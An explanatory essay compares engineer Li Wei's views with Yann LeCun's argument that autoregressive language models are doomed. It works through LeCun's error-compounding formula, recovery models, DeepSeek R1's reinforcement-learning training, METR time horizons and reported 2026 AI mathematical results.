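# Li Wei on Yann LeCun's critique of autoregressive language models

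## Who Li Wei is and what Yann LeCun claims

Li Wei (李维) is a computational linguist and engineer who writes, in Chinese and English, about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Yann LeCun is a computer scientist who helped invent the convolutional neural network, a design that modern image recognition developed from, and who won the Turing Award in 2018. LeCun holds that today's language models, which write one word at a time, will never reach human-level intelligence. He wants researchers to build AI around a world model instead, meaning an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to the AI's own actions. Li Wei thinks language models are on their way to replacing all human labour, including physical labour.

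### Li Wei and his writing

Li Wei publishes under the pen name 立委 on his own blog, on the Chinese science site ScienceNet (科学网) and in a column on Tencent Cloud's developer site. He is a former vice president of engineering for the large-model team at Mobvoi (出门问问), a Beijing company. According to Qu, in *How a former Google scientist is trying to ride the wave*, Mobvoi was one of many Chinese start-ups that rushed into language models after ChatGPT, and it called its model Xuliehouzi, roughly "Sequencing Monkey". Li Wei is not Li Zhifei, Mobvoi's founder and the former Google scientist in Qu's title, or Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who works on world models.

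On 16 February 2025, writing as 立委 (2025), he posted *True Story Behind DeepSeek*, the edited transcript of an interview he gave on a livestream by InfoQ, an outlet for software developers. The interview is about the Chinese company DeepSeek and its model R1, and he does not mention LeCun in it. He may well have answered LeCun by name in other posts, but this interview is only indirect evidence of what he thinks about LeCun's critique. He talks at length about several topics that LeCun also discusses, such as the limits of training on ever more text, so a reader can compare their views, but treating his remarks as a reply to LeCun would be an inference.

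Li Wei also does not connect his views to a training in linguistics, or to the hand-written grammar rules that language software once relied on. He comes closest when he explains why a model that teaches itself to reason does not drift into nonsense. He says such a model can already write coherently when it starts, and that coherence brings a certain order, much as fluent human speech usually reflects organised thinking. A linguist might well say that, but he mentions it only in passing and builds no theory on it.

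Li Wei writes as an engineer. He recalls that when OpenAI gave outsiders a web page for trying GPT-3, years before ChatGPT, he and his colleagues "were already immersed in it". He judges models by whether a company could put them into service. He estimates that even the strongest general models of early 2025 got only 60 to 70% of cases right in a specific line of business, and that a product worth launching needs at least 80 to 85%.

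Li Wei repeats some claims from other people in the interview. He credits Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, with announcing that the era of pre-training was over, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, with forecasting revolutionary productivity gains within three to five years. He also relays a comparison by programmer friends of two ways to adapt a model to a new field, but gives no figures for it. His own contributions are his reading of DeepSeek's research, his ranking of R1 as second only to ChatGPT in impact, and two definitions. He says artificial general intelligence may have arrived when AI can replace 50% of human work, and superintelligence when it can replace 90%. He calls these definitions verifiable, and they are at least more concrete than most, but he does not say how to measure the share of work AI can replace.

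### How an autoregressive model writes

Both men are discussing autoregressive language models. A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An autoregressive model produces its output one token at a time, each conditioned on all the tokens before it.

Suppose a user types "The glass fell off the table and". The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. With invented numbers, it might give "shattered" 40%, "broke" 30%, "bounced" 3% and almost every other token close to zero. The software around the model then picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by the probabilities. If it picks "shattered", it adds that token to the text, and the model computes new probabilities from "The glass fell off the table and shattered". Further rounds add "on", "the", "floor", a full stop and finally a marker that ends the text. In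 a transcript published by PingWest, the speaker describes the same loop of predicting the next token, shifting it into the input and predicting again.

In symbols, the probability that the model gives to a whole text of n tokens is a product:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given everything to its left. Any probability distribution over texts can be written in this form, so the equation itself is harmless. LeCun objects to what happens when a machine generates text this way. If the software had drawn "bounced" in the first round, every later prediction would have had to continue a story about a glass that bounces, because the basic procedure has no step for deleting an earlier token.

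### How developers train one

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. At each position, the training software compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token a little more probable. Scaling a language model has mostly meant doing this with a bigger model, more text and more computing power.

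In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and the training software makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Under outcome supervision only the final answer is scored, while under process supervision the model is rewarded or corrected for each step.

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. Asked for 17 × 24, the model might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then add them to get 408. The same loop produces these steps as ordinary tokens, which then become part of the model's input.

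A reasoning model is a language model trained, mainly by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. Li Wei names OpenAI's o1 as the first, and he admires DeepSeek's R1 because DeepSeek published its method, including an experiment that used only outcome supervision. Reasoning models are still autoregressive, writing token by token, so LeCun's argument should apply to them too, and their outputs are much longer.

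### LeCun's three claims

LeCun's critique contains at least three claims, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others. The public often hears the critique as a single slogan, that language models are a dead end.

LeCun (2024) put the first of them most bluntly in slides for a talk at Harvard on 28 March of that year, writing that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" (LLM is short for large language model). He had given the reason in a series of posts on X, which Scrapbox's *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, a page of notes in Japanese, reproduces. He argued that every token carries some chance of leaving the set of correct answers, so the chance that a whole answer is correct falls exponentially with its length. Better training can reduce the chance of error per token but cannot remove the problem, he argued, and a real solution would have to make the models non-autoregressive while keeping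 them fluent. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he used the word "doomed" again at a New York University seminar on 10 September 2025 and added that such models "are not controllable".

In the Harvard slides, LeCun also criticizes language models for having little knowledge of the reality that words describe, no common sense, no memory, and no ability to plan their answers. These criticisms do not depend on errors accumulating. A model could get nearly every token right and still have no plan, so an answer to the argument about errors would not address them.

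LeCun's second claim is that scaling up language models will not produce human-level AI. He ruled this out absolutely, including within the next two years, in an interview that appears in Chinese translation as Roger's Note's *Yann LeCun: We Won't Reach AGI By Scaling Up LLMS* (June 2025). He was equally dismissive of a "country of geniuses" in a data centre, Amodei's phrase for what AI may soon amount to. He thought it possible to build a system trained on so much data that it could answer any question a reasonable person might ask. Using it would feel like having someone with a doctorate sitting beside you. But he said it would still be a machine for memory and retrieval, unable to invent solutions to new problems as people with doctorates do.

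That last distinction makes the claim easier to test. People can argue indefinitely over whether a machine is "human-level", but it is fairly clear whether one has solved a problem that nobody had solved before. The physicist and Google researcher Adam Brown took the other side in a debate with LeCun that The Decoder covered. Brown compared next-token prediction to biological evolution, in which the simple rule of leaving the most offspring led to everything that has evolved. On that view, we can't infer much about what a model can become from the simplicity of its training goal.

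LeCun's third claim is that human-level AI needs a world model, learned largely from sensory data such as video, because text contains too little information about the physical world. He restated this in Seoul on 12 October 2026, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), which relays his remarks from The Korea Herald. He said a world model would let an AI learn physical laws and real-world causes, and predict the effects of its actions. As evidence that language models lack such a model, he said that any teenager learns to drive with some hours of practice, while no company has built a fully self-driving car or a robot that can do a task without any training for it. His proposed alternative is his own design for learning a world model, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA).

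If the first claim is true, it gives the second a good deal of support, because a flaw built into token-by-token writing would persist in models of any size. The third claim needs separate evidence. Even if text alone proved insufficient, the remedy might be either a new kind of system or a language model that also trains on images, video and the results of its own actions.

### What LeCun grants, and where the two men agree

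LeCun accepts that language models are useful, and his praise has become more specific over time. "I never said LLMs were not useful", he wrote on X, in a post quoted in traeai's *I never said LLMs were not useful*. In his 2024 Harvard slides, he wrote "Performance is amazing" next to a list of faults that includes logical errors and limited reasoning. In an interview dated May 2025, translated as Roger's Note's *Yann LeCun: Human Intelligence is not General Intelligence* (2025), he called the models undoubtedly useful, above all as coding assistants. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that predicting the next word works very well for programming and mathematics, where the sequences are predictable, but that most information in the real world is far harder to predict.

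This last concession creates a problem for his first claim. Programs and proofs are long, and one wrong step can ruin either, so an exponential build-up of errors should do the most damage there. He explains that such sequences are predictable, which amounts to saying that the chance of error per token can become very small in some fields. That shifts the argument from how the models write to what they are writing about.

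Li Wei is closer to LeCun on some of this than his enthusiasm suggests. LeCun complained in the May 2025 transcript that AI has a long history of impressive demonstrations that prove too unreliable for people to use. Li Wei describes the same gap with his 80 to 85% threshold. In February 2025 he also thought that pre-training had used up nearly all the good natural text and "may have indeed hit a wall", and he cited reports of poor returns on GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released. Neither man was relying on more pre-training alone, but Li Wei wanted to add reinforcement learning to the same autoregressive models, while LeCun wants to give up on them as the road to human-level AI.

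They also define the goal differently. LeCun prefers not to use the term "artificial general intelligence" because he thinks human intelligence is not general either. Li Wei measures general intelligence by the share of human work that machines can do. A system that took over more than half of all jobs, mostly desk jobs, would meet his standard, but LeCun could still object that it had not learned to drive.

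### From Meta to AMI Labs

LeCun made the earlier of these statements while working at Meta, which was itself building large language models. He was the founding director of its AI research laboratory from 2013 to 2017 and its chief AI scientist from 2018 to 2025, according to the biography in Brown University's *2026 Lemley Lecture Featuring AI Pioneer Yann LeCun*. He is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, which he founded to build world models, and remains a professor at New York University. AMI stands for "advanced machine intelligence", his alternative to "artificial general intelligence". Readers of *AMI not AGI?* (2025), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, were discussing what he meant by the term in August 2025, before he left Meta.

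The move has not softened his opinions. In January 2026 he warned in a New York Times interview that the industry was heading for a "dead end", according to NYU's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026). On 1 April he told an audience in Providence that "AI sucks" and that systems which manipulate language fool people into thinking the systems are smart, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He gave his reasons for leaving Meta at the RAISE conference that summer, where he still regarded language models as a dead end, as Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. In September he made his case at ECCV, a computer vision conference, in a talk that 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* introduced with the claim that language and tokens alone will never get AI into the physical world. He now has a commercial interest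 in being right about this, which he did not have as Meta's chief AI scientist, although he held the same views then.

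## Whether errors build up when a model writes one token at a time

LeCun's case for calling autoregressive models "doomed" is a short calculation. It uses e, the chance that any one token takes the text out of what he calls, in posts that Scrapbox reproduces, the tree of "correct" answers. He calls it a tree because a question usually has many good answers, which may start alike and then branch. The text is inside the tree as long as it can still be continued into a correct answer.

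The calculation assumes that e is the same at every token. It also assumes that errors are independent, so getting the last hundred tokens right makes the next one neither safer nor riskier. Finally, it assumes that the model cannot undo an error, so a text that has left the tree never gets back in. The chance of surviving one token is then 1 − e, the chance of surviving two is (1 − e)², and for a whole answer of n tokens

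P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

Suppose e is 0.001, or one fatal error per thousand tokens on average. An answer of 1,000 tokens is then correct about 37% of the time, and one of 5,000 tokens less than 1% of the time. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, a blog post on Stanford's computer science site, gives the rule that the chance of a correct answer halves roughly every 0.69/e tokens. That is about 700 tokens when e is 0.001, and about 70 when it is 0.01.

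If better training cuts e to a tenth of its value, the model can write ten times as much before its chance of staying correct falls to the same level, but that chance then keeps falling. This is why LeCun wrote on his September 2025 slides that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)", according to PPC Land.

Miranda rightly accepts the algebra, but the formula is not specific to language models. It would also apply to a mathematician writing a long proof, or to a robot planning many steps ahead with a world model, if their errors met the same conditions. Mathematicians do finish long proofs, because they check their work and go back to fix mistakes. So the argument depends on whether its premises are true of autoregressive models.

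### Whether errors are independent

LeCun states this premise on his slide, with the words "assuming independence of errors". He also called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. Fridman asked him whether a model's training might pull it back towards the truth as it writes.

Independence matters less than it seems to, because a version of the formula holds without it. Let e₁ be the chance of leaving the tree at the first token, e₂ the chance of leaving at the second token if the first was fine, and so on. Then

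P(correct) = (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₙ)

This is true however the errors are related, provided that an answer that leaves the tree can't return to it. LeCun's version also assumes that the chance of error is the same at every token. If that chance shrinks fast enough as the answer goes on, the product need not fall to zero. That could happen where the opening of an answer settles most of what follows. For example, a model that has picked the right method for a calculation may have only routine steps left.

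Errors may also cluster in certain questions. Suppose a model never makes a fatal error on half of the questions and makes one every 500 tokens on the other half. Its average error rate is still 0.001, but at 5,000 tokens it gets about 50% of answers right, where LeCun's formula gives under 1%. At that length, the model is almost always wrong on the harder half. Those answers fail because of difficulty and length together, since even long answers to the easier questions contain no fatal errors.

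People often worry that errors snowball, meaning that one mistake makes the next more likely. This doesn't affect the formula, because if a single error ruins an answer for good, it makes no difference how many follow. Snowballing matters only if the model could have recovered, because it makes recovery harder.

### Whether a model can recover

Suppose that a model which has gone wrong has a chance r, at each token, of getting back to a correct path. Miranda proposes a model of this kind, in which the text is always in one of two states, on track or off track. Over a long text, the share of time on track settles at

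r / (e + r)

With e = 0.001 as before and r = 0.05, that is 0.05/0.051, or about 98%. On average, the model writes 1,000 good tokens before it strays and then takes 20 to recover. The table compares this with LeCun's formula.

| Tokens written | No recovery, e = 0.001: chance that all are correct | No recovery, e = 0.0001: chance that all are correct | Recovery, e = 0.001 and r = 0.05: chance of being on track at that point |
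|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% | 98% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 61% | 98% |
| 50,000 | practically zero | 0.7% | 98% |

The value of r is invented, so this is an illustration, not a measurement of any real model. If r were only as large as e, the model would be on track half the time. Still, the calculation shows that even a modest ability to recover changes the shape of the curve, which reducing e can't do if errors are permanent.

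The last column also concerns a different question from the other two. A model that goes wrong and recovers has still written some wrong tokens, and whether they matter depends on the task. In a chain of thought they may only take extra time, since the user wants the final answer. In the earlier example of 17 × 24, a model that writes that 17 × 4 is 64 will get 404. It might then notice that the last digit has to be 8, because 7 × 4 is 28, and write a correction that makes its answer right, even though the wrong tokens are still there.

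By LeCun's definition, that slip never left the tree of correct answers, because a correct answer could still follow it. If e counts only errors that the model can't repair later, the no-recovery premise is true by definition. But e may then be far smaller than the rate at which models make visible mistakes, and we can't measure it by counting those mistakes.

Chess is a better case for LeCun, because a player can't take back a move. In *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong where the example comes up, one commenter called LeCun "trivially wrong" because "inner monologue works", using an older name for chain of thought. The commenter also suspected that, if models do lose track of a game, chess notation may be part of the cause, because it is so compressed that a model which misreads a single letter can lose track of the whole position. The commenter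 did not know whether anyone had tried having a model check each move against a full description of the board.

Corrections can also come from outside the model. Miranda's example is Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. When the checker rejects a step, the surrounding software can throw it away and have the model try again, so the system can delete tokens even though the model can't. Miranda proposes plotting success against length for such systems to see whether the recovery model fits better than (1 − e)ⁿ, but he gives no results yet. If the recovery model does fit better, he argues, researchers should compare autoregressive models with and without a checker. LeCun prefers to compare them with energy-based models, which score a whole candidate answer at once.

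### What Li Wei says about accumulating errors

Li Wei comes closest to addressing this argument in a post of 20 March 2025, 立委 (2025), *03 deep research*. He does not name LeCun, but he begins with the accumulation of errors in autoregressive models and rejects the premise that a model cannot recover from them. He writes that small deviations need not add up, because every new token is also a chance to correct them, just as an experienced driver keeps a car on course by constantly adjusting the wheel. He thinks this correction outweighs the accumulation of errors, and he calls it a core reason for the success of GPT models.

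Much of the wording in Li Wei's post is probably not his own. The post opens with what is plainly an AI research tool accepting an assignment, and it ends with an appendix labelled "Gemini Deep Research", the name of a Google tool. But Li Wei published the post under his own name, so it is fair to hold him to its claims.

He never mentions independence, although his driver is a good example of errors that are not independent, since each adjustment depends on the drift before it. The comparison has a weakness, however, because a driver can see the road, while a model writing without tools has only the question and its own text to work from. If it has reproduced a number wrongly from memory, neither will show the mistake. Steering also works on small, gradual deviations. That suits style and phrasing, where a better word can follow a clumsy one, but a wrong date isn't a small deviation that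 can be corrected gradually.

Li Wei partly allows for this. He says that models correct themselves more easily in arithmetic, where clear rules let them test a result, and that deviations may build up more in abstract reasoning, which has fewer steps that anyone can verify. Later in the same post he warns that long chains of thought tend to accumulate errors when their context becomes inconsistent. He advises having the language model work out what the question means and translate it into a formal language, then letting an outside program such as the mathematics engine Wolfram Alpha compute the answer. This reduces the number of tokens in which the model can go wrong, so an engineer who took LeCun's formula seriously might recommend the same approach.

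According to the appendix, models correct about 68% of their logical errors in later steps of standard mathematical reasoning. The only source given for this figure is "User Input 1", meaning text that somebody had fed into the tool. The appendix names no study, model or set of problems, so the figure is not evidence about the size of r.

Li Wei had described the limits of self-correction a month earlier, in 立委 (2025), *Does the New Reasoning Paradigm (Query+CoT+Answer) Support a New Scaling Law?*. There he insisted that DeepSeek's R1 still only predicts the next token, in one direction. He wrote that its chain of thought follows habits it acquired in training, and that it does not explore several lines of reasoning while it answers, the way the Go program AlphaGo explored possible moves. LeCun could agree with this. It is also compatible with the steering comparison, because a model that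 only moves forward can still write that its last step was wrong, though its training limits how well it does so. The Gemini appendix also credits its user, presumably Li Wei, with observing that reasoning models get stuck in loops and have false epiphanies, which add to e when they lead a model to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### Whether coherence is enough

In Li Wei's February 2025 interview, InfoQ asked him what stops a model from "suddenly writing poetry while coding" when it writes a chain of thought freely. He replied that this hardly ever happens. He admitted that many people had shared the worry, because DeepSeek had trained its experimental model R1-Zero with outcome supervision alone, which he compared to flying a kite on a single string and fearing that it might nosedive. He thought the model stayed on course because its training started from V3, which could already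 write coherently. He granted that the order that coherence brings is "not equivalent to pure logic", but he thought it was enough to prevent completely unreasonable deviations.

He was answering the interviewer's question about wandering off the subject. LeCun's argument, however, is about leaving the set of correct answers, which a text can do while staying coherent. In the multiplication above, "17 × 4 is 64, so the total is 404" is fluent and orderly but wrong. Coherence can even entrench a mistake, because the most natural continuation of a text that contains a false statement is often consistent with that statement.

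Reasoning models also sometimes give a correct final answer despite faulty reasoning, which Liu, Lu and Wei call a critical and often overlooked problem in *Survey on Hallucination in Reasoning Large Language Model*. A test that scores only final answers would count those cases as successes.

So Li Wei's explanation doesn't fully answer LeCun. Coherence keeps a model on the subject long enough that it might detect an error, but to do so it also needs something to check against, such as a rule of arithmetic, the original text or the output of a program.

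### What success on long tasks shows

If errors built up as fast as the example with e = 0.001 suggests, language models would be useless for long work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tests this fairly directly by measuring their time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

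METR measures tasks in hours of human work, not tokens, but a model working on a task that would take a programmer more than three days will almost certainly write far more than 5,000 tokens. If it writes 100,000, e would have to be about 7 in a million for it to succeed half the time under LeCun's formula. Either fatal errors have become that rare or the models are recovering from many of their errors, and we can't tell which from time horizons alone. A smaller e can always explain a longer horizon, but if e keeps halving every few months, "doomed" is the wrong word for what the formula predicts. LeCun gives no reason why e should stop falling while it is still high enough to matter.

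A 50% success rate is far from reliable. If failures occurred at a constant rate per hour of human work, as in a version of LeCun's formula, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 hours, 90% on tasks of about 4 hours, and 99% only on tasks of about 23 minutes. METR did not measure these figures, which follow from the assumed constant rate. The real curve may well be flatter, with more failures on short tasks and more successes on very long ones. On the same assumption, the model would meet Li Wei's threshold of 80 to 85% for a product worth launching on tasks of up to roughly six to nine hours.

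The 50% success rate could mean that the model has a 50% chance on each attempt at any task, or that it always succeeds at half of the tasks and never at the rest. In the first case, a company that can reliably check results could run the model four times and get at least one success about 94% of the time. In the second, running it again would not help.

METR's tasks also suit recovery unusually well. A model writing software can run its program, read the error message and try again, so it gets the kind of feedback that Li Wei's driver gets from seeing the road. The results are therefore strong evidence against the claim that token-by-token writing must break down as the output gets longer. We can infer much less from them about a long legal opinion or a historical essay, where a mistake may produce no error message and the model may never notice it.

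## Whether scaling and reasoning training can take language models further

In the 2025 interview that Roger's Note translates, LeCun said that merely scaling up language models would never produce human-level AI, and that the resulting systems would retrieve answers but not invent solutions to new problems.

The word "merely" leaves room to accept the first part and still expect language models to go much further with a different kind of training, which is roughly Li Wei's position. The first part is no longer very controversial. Semafor's *AI 'godfather' LeCun slights Meta's superintelligence chief Wang* (January 2026) called it "more or less consensus". The claim about invention is more contested and easier to test.

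### Li Wei on the limits of pre-training

In the interview that 立委 posted in February 2025, Li Wei called GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released the previous May, a milestone that proved ChatGPT could be improved on. He did not discuss the original GPT-4. He thought GPT-4o and DeepSeek's V3 already wrote so smoothly that there seemed to be little left to improve. The exceptions were classical Chinese poetry and imitating the writer Lu Xun, which he said models before R1 failed at. He suspected that those models had been trained on too little good Chinese text.

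Two days before the interview appeared, Li Wei had published a post that comes close to answering LeCun's description of language models as memory and retrieval, though it doesn't mention him. Li Wei wrote that "LLMs are not databases" and argued that training compresses text into general patterns and is not meant to store rare details. Even a simple sentence like "cat chases mouse" involves facts about species, hunting, movement and who is doing what to whom. These combine in so many ways that a model needs enormous amounts of varied text to separate them. This reasonably explains how a model can handle sentences it has never seen. It doesn't show that a model can invent anything, since a system that has learned general patterns might still apply them only to familiar kinds of problem.

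His view of pre-training changed quickly. On 14 February he wrote that its scaling laws, the regular improvements that come with more data and computing power, had proved quite sustainable. In the interview he said pre-training "may have indeed hit a wall". By 3 March he was writing, in *The Three-Stage Scaling Laws Large Language Models* (立委, 2025), that the laws appeared to have plateaued. He may have meant that pre-training had a long run which was now ending. But his evidence was thin, mainly the delay to GPT-5 and the opinions of people like Sutskever. Similar reports had been circulating since late 2024. According to Understanding AI's *Are transformer-based foundation models running out of steam?*, The Information reported at that time that OpenAI's next model had improved on its predecessors by far less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3.

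Li Wei and LeCun nearly agreed on this question. Li Wei ended his 14 February post by saying that reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) would probably take new breakthroughs, not just more of the existing methods. He doubted that reasoning models would scale for long, because a longer chain of thought makes every user wait. But he expected reinforcement learning to take existing models further, and his main evidence was DeepSeek's R1.

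### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes two models. R1-Zero was the experiment and R1 was the product. DeepSeek started R1-Zero from the base version of V3, which had been through pre-training but had not learned to follow instructions, and gave it no worked examples of reasoning to imitate. Training then repeated the following steps:

1. The software gives the model a problem with a checkable answer, usually in mathematics or programming, and asks it to write its reasoning first and its answer second.
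2. The model writes a group of different attempts at the same problem.
3. A program scores each attempt. It compares a mathematical answer with the known one, or runs the code against tests. It also rewards the model for using the requested layout, but gives nothing for good individual steps.
4. The software makes every token in the better attempts a little more probable and every token in the worse ones a little less probable.

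The method is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). If the attempts receive rewards r₁, r₂, …, each attempt's "advantage", which sets the direction and strength of the adjustment, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts, of which 4 are right and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Older methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) train a second model to estimate how well an attempt should do, which takes a lot of extra memory and computing power. GRPO uses the group's average instead. The supplement to the version in Nature, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), explains this difference in detail. In *The State of Reinforcement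 Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Raschka describes R1 as part of a wider move from rewards based on human preferences to rewards that a program can verify.

Under this formula, if all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts would succeed at least once in only about 1.6% of such groups. So outcome supervision depends on the base model already succeeding sometimes. It is also crude, because when the final answer is right, mistaken steps get the same credit as useful ones.

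Even so, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers to each question. The model's chains of thought grew much longer without anyone asking for this, and it began to recheck its own work. Its output also mixed languages and was hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek therefore added a first stage of fine-tuning on several thousand readable examples of reasoning, and two later stages to make the model more useful in general.

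The table gives the report's scores for V3, R1 and the version of OpenAI's o1 from December 2024.

| Test | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, percentile among human contestants) | 58.7 | 96.3 | 96.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 42.0% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
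| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 88.5% | 90.8% | 91.8% |

V3 and R1 come from the same pre-training, yet R1 scored twice as high on the AIME and only slightly higher on MMLU, which depends more on knowledge. This difference is hard to explain if a language model is only a memory, since the memory had barely changed. But AIME problems are new examples of familiar types, so these scores don't show that R1 could invent a solution to a problem nobody had solved. The gain on SWE-bench was also modest. DeepSeek said it had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking each attempt took too long.

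### How much of Li Wei's reading the paper supports

Li Wei's main conclusion was that process supervision "isn't actually necessary" for reasoning. He thought this mattered because step-by-step training data is expensive and hard to collect, so most teams had assumed they couldn't build reasoning models. DeepSeek's paper supports him for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, but much less for fields where answers can't be checked this way. DeepSeek also reported that it had tried rewarding individual steps and had difficulty, partly because it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct.

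Li Wei compared R1-Zero to AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. The comparison is partly right, since both systems produced their own training examples and learned from the results. But AlphaZero began with random moves, while R1-Zero began with a model trained on a large share of what people have written. Li Wei acknowledged this difference when he credited V3 with keeping the reasoning coherent. DeepSeek also supplied R1-Zero with problems and answers. Another difference is that AlphaZero searched through possible moves before choosing one. DeepSeek reported that it tried a similar search without success, because text has far more possible continuations than a board game and the model that judged unfinished answers was hard to train.

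His claim about literature is the weakest of the three. He said that R1 had overcome earlier models' failures with classical poetry and Lu Xun's style, and that DeepSeek knew how to transfer reasoning ability from science to literature, though he also gave some credit to better Chinese data. The Nature paper reports results on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model compares a system's answers to general requests with those of a reference model. Adjusted for length, R1's win rate was 87.6% and V3's was 70.0%. But R1-Zero, which had only the reasoning training, won 24.7%. R1's score rose from 62.1% to 87.6% in the last stage of training, when DeepSeek added rewards based on human preferences. An earlier stage had included about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks that need little reasoning. R1 may well write better poetry than V3, but the paper doesn't test that, and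 its figures suggest that much of the general improvement came from more conventional training.

### What still stood in the way

Li Wei did not think R1 was ready to transform the economy. Models without adaptation fell short of the 80 to 85% accuracy he thought a product needed, and he saw reinforcement learning as a new way to close the gap. His programmer friends had found that it beat fine-tuning on examples but needed far more computing power. According to DeepSeek's figures, training R1-Zero took about 101,000 hours of processor time, which would cost roughly $200,000 to rent. That is a lot for a small firm adapting a model to its own business, but it was less than 4% of what training V3 had taken.

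He also thought that language models had not yet changed daily life as much as the food delivery, taxi and video apps of the smartphone era. LeCun was, if anything, more optimistic. In the interview in Roger's Note, he defended Meta's spending on data centres by saying that a billion people would probably use AI assistants regularly even if no new paradigm arrived within three years.

By March 2025 Li Wei had become more hopeful about reasoning as well. He had been trying OpenAI's "deep research" feature, which searches the web and can work for ten minutes on one report. He took it as an early sign that models would do better with more time. In the 立委 post of 3 March he imagined models spending hours or days on projects that would take human researchers months or years, or that humans could not complete at all.

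### Two standards for success

Li Wei defined AGI as AI that can replace 50% of human work. He expected that half of society could then live decently without working, perhaps on a universal basic income. He defined superintelligence as AI that can replace 90% of human work, and he expected it to bring a kind of technological utopia. He rejected the common argument that AI will create as many jobs as it destroys, because he thought AI would soon take over the new jobs too.

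The percentages are less precise than they look. AI would score 50% whether it did half the tasks in every job or every task in half the jobs, but the two outcomes would produce very different societies. The result also depends on whether one counts the jobs of 2025 or those that exist at the time of measurement.

LeCun's standard is a list of abilities. In the title of a lecture at Columbia University, he asked for systems that can "learn, remember, reason, plan, have common sense", as Currin (2024) reports in *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*. A robot with a teenager's common sense could meet much of that standard and still replace no workers if it cost too much.

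### The mathematical results of 2026

An episode in October 2025 seemed to support LeCun's view. An OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found existing solutions in papers unknown to the person who keeps the list of Erdős problems. This was retrieval, as LeCun would have predicted, and Ha (2025) reports in *OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math* that he mocked the company for the announcement.

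In July 2026, an Anthropic model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when one set of polynomial equations can be reversed by another (Fortune, 2026). The mathematician Terence Tao judged in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

The clearest test of LeCun's claim came in October 2026. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. Many results in computer science relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the number of steps any method needs in the worst case grows exponentially with n. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) disproved it with a method whose exponent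 grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI released a refutation by its own AI that month, with a computer-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow (October 2026) reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. People had posed the problem, but there was no known solution to retrieve.

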